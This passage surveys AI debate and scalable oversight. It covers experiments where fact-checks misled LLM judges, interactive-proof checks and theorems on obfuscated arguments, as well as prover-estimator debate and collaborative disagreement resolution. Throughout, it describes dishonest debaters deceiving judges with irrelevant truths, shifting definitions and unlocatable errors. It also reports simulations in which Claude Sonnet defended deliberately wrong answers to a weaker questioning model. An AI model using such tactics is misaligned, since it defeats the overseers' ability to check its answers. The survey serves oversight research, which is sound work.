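The 70B judge had little room to improve, since checks could correct at most six of its verdicts but could make 312 correct ones wrong. A similar problem arose in the experiments in *Confirmation bias*. People could search the internet freely to check an AI's answers, but more structured help didn't make them more accurate overall than simply consulting the AI, which was already highly accurate.

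### How the checks misled the judges

Marcellino read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and incorrectly with them, and found two main causes.

In about 60% of the 70B judge's reversals, the oracle rejected a claim by the honest debater that was true or roughly true. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone disputed the penalty. The oracle answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to have lied.

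In about 80% of the 8B judge's reversals, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this debater had the better case. In the blockade debate, for instance, the judge might check whether the Compact's bronze industry had relied on eastern tin. A "yes" wouldn't help settle the question, because the Compact could have relied on that tin and still gained more than it lost.

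A confirmed fact supports an answer only if the fact is more likely when that answer is true. It may also be evidence of the speaker's general honesty, but usually only weak evidence. Suppose 95% of the honest debater's checkable statements are true, and 80% of the dishonest debater's are, because a misleading case can consist mostly of real facts. If a judge who has no idea which debater is honest checks one statement and finds it true, the chance that its speaker is honest rises only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%.

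A false statement is much stronger evidence, since it lowers that chance to 20%. But if the oracle also rejects one true statement in ten, a rejection lowers it only to 34%. A judge who was 98% sure of the honest debater should still be about 96% sure after a rejection.

More answers from the oracle would never make a judge less accurate on average if it weighed them correctly, because it could ignore the useless ones. The judges in this experiment trusted the oracle too much, or drew conclusions that its answers didn't support.

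Better fact-checking alone won't prevent this, because debaters can still choose which true claims to present, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. People also misread fact-checks. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes an earlier finding that labelling some headlines as false made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate to readers. The 8B judge inferred too much from a confirmation rather than from a missing label.

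### How much of the result holds up

The 318 transcripts provide less evidence than 318 independent debates would. Three debates about the same question share the same facts and answers, so a judge who gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the results in a group always agree and the whole group counts as one observation.

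On that cautious assumption, Marcellino has 106 observations for each number of checks. With two checks, the 70B judge's errors rise from about 2 to about 10, and the 8B judge's from about 20 to about 28. By an exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for the 70B judge and about 25% of the time for the 8B judge.

These rough figures don't account for each judge having read the same transcripts with and without checks. Comparing the verdicts transcript by transcript might give a clearer answer, and Marcellino has published the data needed. But two checks was the worst of the three small allowances for both judges, so singling it out exaggerates the harm. All the questions also come from only three worlds, so even 106 may overstate the number of independent observations.

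The perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence because it rests on only 39 cases. When there are no errors, the usual confidence interval formula gives a margin of zero, which is too small for so few cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such formulas with fewer than a few hundred cases. An exact calculation puts the upper limit on the true error rate at 7.4%. If the 39 transcripts came from 13 questions and each question counts once, the limit is about 21%. Even a judge with the 1.9% error rate seen without checks would get all 39 right nearly half the time, so the result doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

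The oracle also caused some of the errors. If it caused 60% of the 70B judge's reversals at two checks, as it did overall, a perfect oracle would have prevented 14 to 18 of the 30 errors. The dishonest debater would still have won about 4% to 5% of the debates, compared with 1.9% without checks, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

Better questions are part of the remedy. "Did the Directorate pay the penalty?" should get a "yes" and "Did anyone dispute it?" should get a "not addressed", and neither answer would hurt the honest debater. But models make fact-checking mistakes even with the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten model judges read identical evidence about each claim. Their accuracy, averaged so that each type of verdict counts equally, ranged from 72% to 85% on one collection of claims and from 48% to 72% on another.

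The evidence for harm is strongest for the 70B judge, because the oracle caused most of its reversals. The 8B judge's own reasoning caused most of its reversals, and its overall decline could be due to chance. That judge may also have been too weak for this task, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of capability. The experiment shows that judges sometimes trust a speaker because of a true but irrelevant fact. It gives no sign that one to five checks helped, but it doesn't establish that a few checks are generally worse than none.

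### Counting only the checks that a false claim could fail

The check on the Compact's tin is useless because the oracle would say "yes" whichever answer was right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) avoids this problem by counting a passed check as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The paper's protocol has a human judge and one AI adviser, with no opponent.

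Their main example is an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The review goes like this:

1. Before the conversation, the judge lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap.
2. The judge draws one requirement at random and asks the AI for the relevant entries.
3. The judge compares these with the original records. If the check fails, the judge rejects the claim.
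4. If the check passes, the judge adds to a running evidence score and draws again. The judge accepts the claim once the score reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if the allowed number of rounds runs out first.

The score depends on how likely a false claim is to pass. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so a random draw finds a failure with probability at least 1/J. A false claim therefore passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. The judge may also make mistakes. If the judge performs each check correctly with probability at least c, and every botched check passes in the worst case, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

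q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

With 100 requirements and a judge who is 90% reliable, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991.

The evidence score starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check sets it to 0. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, the judge waits until the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. When the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most q̄, so the score can't grow on average, like a gambler's money in a game that is at best fair. A gambler who starts such a game with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The bound holds however the AI adapts its answers, and the judge doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance.

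How many checks this takes depends mostly on how likely each one is to expose an error:

| Claim and method | Chance that a correct check exposes an error | Judge's reliability | Passed checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices, random test | At least 1/2 | About 99% | 5 |
| Schedule, random requirement every time | At least 1/100 | 90% | 332 |
| Schedule, random requirement a fifth of the time | At least 1/500 | 90% | 1,663 |

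In the first row, the AI claims that multiplying the tables of numbers A and B gives C. The judge picks a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, wherever the error is. In the last row, the judge spends most rounds asking about whatever looks suspicious in the conversation. The judge may find a conflict this way, but with no guaranteed minimum probability, so these questions add nothing to the score.

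If the judge can make only 20 checks, the protocol rejects every schedule, because the score reaches only about 1.2 even when all 20 pass. A judge who made no mistakes could find out whether the schedule meets all 100 requirements by checking each one once, which would take far fewer than 332 checks.

Under this rule, the check on the Compact's tin would not change the score, because a false answer would pass it every time (q = 1). But the rule does not correct for an oracle that rejects true claims, and it could make such errors more harmful, because one failed check ends the review. If each check wrongly rejected a true claim 5% of the time, the claim would pass five checks with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and would almost never pass 332.

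The guarantee also depends on having a complete list of requirements, or a similar test, that any false claim might fail. A schedule has such a list, but the blockade question doesn't, because the judge has to weigh lost tin against new iron. The records must be correct too, since an answer that matches a mistaken source may still be wrong.

The judge's reliability is the hardest number to justify. An average success rate isn't enough, because the reliability must hold in every round, even when the AI words a truthful answer so as to confuse the judge. Zhang and colleagues assume values for this reliability and haven't tested the protocol on people.

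The experimenters also ran simulations in which a second language model questioned the first, but without the prescribed checks or the evidence score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. Haiku accepted 9.1% when the experimenters also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be chance. On a harder exam where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32.1% of the answers that started out wrong and 25.0% of those that started out right, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. Questioning alone gave no protection on that exam, though these simulations can't show whether bounded checks would have.

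A rival AI could make the schedule review much shorter. If it knew of a conflict, it could name the two overlapping sessions, and the judge could confirm the conflict with one check. But if it reported no conflict, the judge could accept the schedule only by trusting that the rival would have found and reported any that existed.

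## Narrowing a dispute to one step, and arguments whose faulty step cannot be found

An error in a long calculation or argument is harder to point out than two clashing conference sessions, because there may be millions of steps, most of which may not be written down. The debaters can still narrow the dispute to a single step if the honest one can always tell which part of the opponent's case is false. Much of the later theory of debate is about what to do when the honest debater can't identify the false part.

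### Halving a count of primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some huge number. The judge can't test every number in the range, so Alice must also give a count for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, since two correct counts would add up to the correct total. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice gives counts for its two halves, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge can test.

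There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). If Alice claims seven, the debate might go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | False half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 8, 1 for 9 | 9 |

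The judge tests 9, finds that it equals 3 × 3, and rules for Bob. The judge's only other task is to check that Alice's counts add up in each round. If Alice had told the truth, both halves would have been true, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about one number.

A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n rounds, so 40 rounds are enough for about a trillion numbers. In each round, Alice may give only two counts and Bob may make only one choice. The debate still works because each count is a claim about many numbers at once, which the debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model couldn't make.

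The same method can settle a dispute about a long computer simulation. Alice gives the state at the end and the state halfway through, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the half he chose until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. The simulation must not involve chance, or two honest runs could differ. The debaters can divide an ordinary argument in the same way if it is a chain of steps. Alice states the conclusion of the first half, and Bob chooses which half to discuss.

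### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove how much a perfect debate could settle. Their theorem concerns PSPACE, the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Counting primes fits within this limit, because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time and remember only the current number and the running total. So does working out perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves.

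According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a judge that runs in polynomial time and reaches the right answer if two debaters play perfectly for a polynomial number of turns. Without debaters, the judge can answer only the questions it can solve itself. With a single adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check. Theorists believe that both groups are much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

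The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The prime-counting game depends most on the second assumption. Bob has to know how many primes the false half really contains in order to name it, and counting them may be nearly as hard as the original problem. With unlimited computing power, he can count them in every round. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

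### How little the judge has to read

If the debaters are that powerful, the judge can reach the right verdict after reading very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly.

Their simplest protocol applies to a circuit, a network of logic gates that each combine two bits into one:

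1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, as Alice recorded them.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice and looks up three bits in Alice's record, namely that gate's output and its two inputs.

If Alice's final answer is false, a faulty gate must exist. Anyone who followed the gates in order from the question to the answer would come to a first false output. The inputs to that gate would still be true, so the output can't follow from them. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits, which means the judge reads at most

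log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, that is 23 bits.

Some problems in PSPACE may need circuits far too large to write down. For these, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have made to judge that debate, and Bob names a step that is wrong. The calculation has only polynomially many steps, so the judge reads O(log n) bits, or at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the question's length n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, that any problem for which O(log n) bits are enough belongs to a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE, in which the computer also receives a hint that depends only on the question's length.

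The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. If every bit of the question can affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, so ℓ has to be at least log₂(n). For a question of a million bits, this minimum is about 20. The paper gives 20 as the approximate number of bits the judge must read however complex the problem is, but the proof allows for more. If the judge's own calculation took n³ gates, for example, the proof would allow up to 63 bits.

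A judge may need to read only a few bits and still find them hard to assess. In the million-gate example, Alice discloses over a million bits and the judge ignores nearly all of them, but the judge must know how the circuit fits together and what the named gate should do. That is easy for a logic gate. In an argument about medicine or law, one step might take a page to state and years of training to assess. The theorem limits how many places the judge has to look, but little can be inferred from it about how hard it is to understand what is there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open questions, including whether debates between real language models need as few bits as the theory predicts, and what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

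### Debates between people in 2019 and 2020

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how evaluators can get correct answers from experts in subjects the evaluators don't know. The debaters were people, so the team had already seen how limited debaters behave. The rules required a debater to break an answer into smaller claims. The opponent chose one to challenge, and the debate continued on that claim alone.

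Dishonest debaters found ways around this. One was to use an ambiguous word and decide what it meant only after the challenge. Suppose a debater says that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are really four. If challenged, the debater can defend the count of three by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the count of two by listing 5 and 7. Each list is correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but the debater has counted 5 twice in the total.

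The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a version of the opponent from before the challenge and quote its answer. That version doesn't know which claim will be challenged, so it can't choose whichever definition is convenient. The team also had judges decide which of two answers was better instead of whether each was true, since truth often depended on definitions. Debaters could pause to argue about which answer the claims so far supported.

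*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that even with these repairs, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The finding came from further debates with human judges, paid contractors and several researchers who debated many times. Barnes and Christiano called such arguments obfuscated and had no fix for them. The honest debater may be certain that an obfuscated argument is wrong, because its conclusion is false, and still be unable to say where it goes wrong.

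These arguments arose naturally in the experiments, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) takes as a sign that debaters in some settings would tend towards obfuscation.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In Barnes and Christiano's own example, x is the product of two enormous secret primes. Alice falsely claims that x is prime, arguing that no number from 2 up to the square root of x divides it. This would prove her claim if it were true, but exactly one number in that range divides x.

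Bob knows that she is wrong, because a quick procedure called the Miller–Rabin test shows that x is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal what divides x. Nobody knows a fast way to find a divisor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

Alice splits her argument into two claims, that the lower half of the range contains no divisor and that the upper half contains none. One of these is false, and Bob may challenge it, but he can only guess which it is. If he guesses wrong, he is disputing a true claim and will lose. If he guesses correctly, Alice splits that half and he has to guess again. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, and the debate would need hundreds of rounds for numbers of the size used in encryption.

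Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, and she doesn't need to, because she only has to split the question so that the error is hard for anyone to find.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against every argument that the opponent calls false. If x had been prime, an honest Alice could have made the same argument and a dishonest Bob could have insisted that it contained an error he couldn't locate, so the judge couldn't tell the two debates apart. Loosening the limit wouldn't help Bob much. If he could name ten steps of a 1,000-step argument instead of one, his chance of including the false step would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

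In this example, a judge who trusted the Miller–Rabin test could settle the question without a debate. The example stands for harder questions, in which the honest debater has good reasons that the judge can't assess. It also shows how much the PSPACE theorem depends on the debaters having unlimited computing power, since with it Bob would find the divisor.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offered a partial solution. One debater writes out the complete argument at the start, down to steps that a person could judge, instead of splitting claims as the debate goes along. The other debater can name any false step, and the judge has to assess only that one.

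Alice can no longer hide an error behind steps that nobody has worked out. Bob may need a long time to check the whole argument, but only about as long as Alice needed to write it. An honest debater with a realistic amount of computing power can always win.

The drawback is the length of the argument. Suppose each claim rests on ten smaller ones, and it takes six such levels to reach claims a person can judge. The full argument then has 10⁶, or a million, steps at the lowest level. For a computer program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every possible objection in advance.

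An AI system might not be able to produce such a document at all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own route to an answer can be short while the version a person could judge is too long to write. Splitting claims during the debate means the debaters write out only the part in dispute, but it also makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

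Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first released in 2025, keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the false claim. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into smaller claims.
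3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. If those new probabilities imply something different from his earlier one, Alice gains when she predicted the direction of the difference and loses when she got it backwards. The amount depends on the size of the difference.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

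Alice now has to find Bob's mistake. Suppose she falsely argues that x is prime by dividing the possible divisors into ten ranges and claiming that each contains no divisor of x. Bob knows that one range contains a divisor but not which one, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't tell which claim is false either. Whichever she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten again, his new estimates will be off by about one point. She gains almost nothing, because she can't show that any of his probabilities is unreasonable.

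If Alice is honest and Bob isn't, she can expose him. Suppose the correct answer is yes and Bob gives it a 20% probability. When Alice breaks the claim into smaller ones, he can give them probabilities that fit his 20%, but at least one will be wrong, and she can pursue that one. If he instead gives the true probabilities, they contradict his 20%, and her reward is the difference. The rewards grow each round, so catching him late makes up for earlier losses.

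### Why the argument has to be stable

This protection has a gap, because Bob can spread a large lie over many small errors. Suppose x is prime and Bob dishonestly says there is no chance that it is. Alice makes the same ten claims, all true this time, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only 10 points, and in the next round by about one point. Bob gives the same probabilities as he did when Alice was lying, so the rules can't reward her in one case and not the other.

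Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. A low ρ means small doubts about the smaller claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

A claim about published research shows the difference. Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most of 99 papers correctly support it.

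| Papers said to support the drug | Papers that must be wrong to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17 of the 66 | 66/17, about 4 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 of the 50 | 50 |

The first argument still holds if a few of its papers are wrong, but the second fails if even one is, as does any argument whose parts must all be true. With ten such parts, ρ is 10, which is why the protocol fails to reward the honest proof that x is prime.

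Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest Alice has a stable argument and can answer every claim in it, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times she breaks a claim down. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256. They also prove that if Alice answers correctly only 70% of the time, some Bob can hold her average payoff to about 70% of that amount. So Alice does best by telling the truth. The limit on a lying Alice's payoff holds even when her argument is unstable. An unstable argument may therefore keep the developer from getting a correct answer, but it doesn't let a false one win.

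The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a lie can still succeed on some of them. It also assumes that Bob adapts to Alice's strategy, so the researchers suggest training him several times for each update to her.

Finding a good enough Bob may be the hardest part in practice. The proof shows that one exists, but it builds his strategy with a procedure that consults the true answers, which no developer would have. Developers would have to find him through training instead. The bound on the compute he needs also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, although a strategy that needs less compute might exist.

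No experiment has tested the paper's protocol. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier version, whose definition of stability didn't work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might support mathematical claims with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

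### Choosing a step at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob then does one of two things:

- If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, he points this out and Alice loses.
- Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim.

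After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that is left.

If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the drug, Bob picks one of those 66 at random. If the majority really goes the other way, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so he has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one, even if he doesn't know which papers are flawed. If Alice says that 50 papers support the drug, he might have only a 1-in-50 chance, but he can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive. For other kinds of arguments, Bob solves a standard optimization problem to find the probability with which he should pick each claim.

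The chance of catching a false answer in one debate of d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d, or 1 in 64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. An honest Alice never loses in this model, so a single loss shows that her answer is false, and repeating the debate raises the chance of seeing one. About 190 repetitions catch a false answer with 95% probability. Checking every claim in a three-level argument with 99 claims at each step would instead take 99³, or nearly a million, judgments.

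This guarantee is stronger than prover-estimator debate's because it holds for every question, not only on average. Each debater also does best by following the honest strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

However, repetition makes the judge's mistakes matter more. In the model, the human judgment at the end is correct by definition. If a real judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 debates. A developer would then need to compare how often she lost, which takes more debates. Li and colleagues ran no experiments, so how well the protocol tolerates such errors is unknown.

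The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every level, then finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d human judgments. The paper therefore calls the protocol instance-optimal, meaning nearly the best possible for each question. The proof assumes that the only way to learn anything about a human judgment is to ask for it. A protocol might do better if Bob could use his own ability to solve the smaller problems.

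The result doesn't solve the problem in the prime-counting game. Alice's total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2 in every round, and over n rounds the guaranteed chance of catching her is 1 in 2ⁿ, no better than Bob's guesses about the divisor of x. The honest debater still needs to find the faulty step when an argument requires every step to be right.

### Experts who look for their disagreement together

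All of these protocols set the debaters against each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI experts instead work together to try to identify the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise or reasoning step. After each exchange, an expert may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then a weaker judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

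The experimenters used difficult multiple-choice questions, including graduate-level science. They kept the 620 cases in which the two experts gave different answers and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, saw the whole question but usually couldn't answer it. In one comparison, the experts debated for five turns, and each had to defend its first answer throughout. In another, the experts wrote without seeing each other's arguments. The table shows accuracy for each pair of experts.

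| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert's first answers | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. It did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The debates were of little use. On each question exactly one of the two experts was right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%.

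The improvement came mostly from the experts. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the answer they agreed on 605 times out of 607. The judge was therefore relaying the experts' conclusion more than checking it. A judge who always accepted the better expert's first answer would have done slightly better on average, though in practice the judge might not know which expert was better.

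When the experts agreed on a wrong answer, the judge probably could not tell from the discussion that it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues had each expert rate its confidence as high, medium or low, and scored how far these ratings were from the truth. The scores imply that the experts usually reported high confidence whether they settled on the right answer or the wrong one.

The advantage also depended on a weak judge. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed by about 3 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn from the conflict between two opposing cases, which is missing once the experts have agreed.

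The method also relies on honest experts, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A dishonest expert who persuaded the other would almost certainly persuade the judge too. Even two honest experts might fail to find the crux of an obfuscated argument, since searching together doesn't make the faulty step easier to find.
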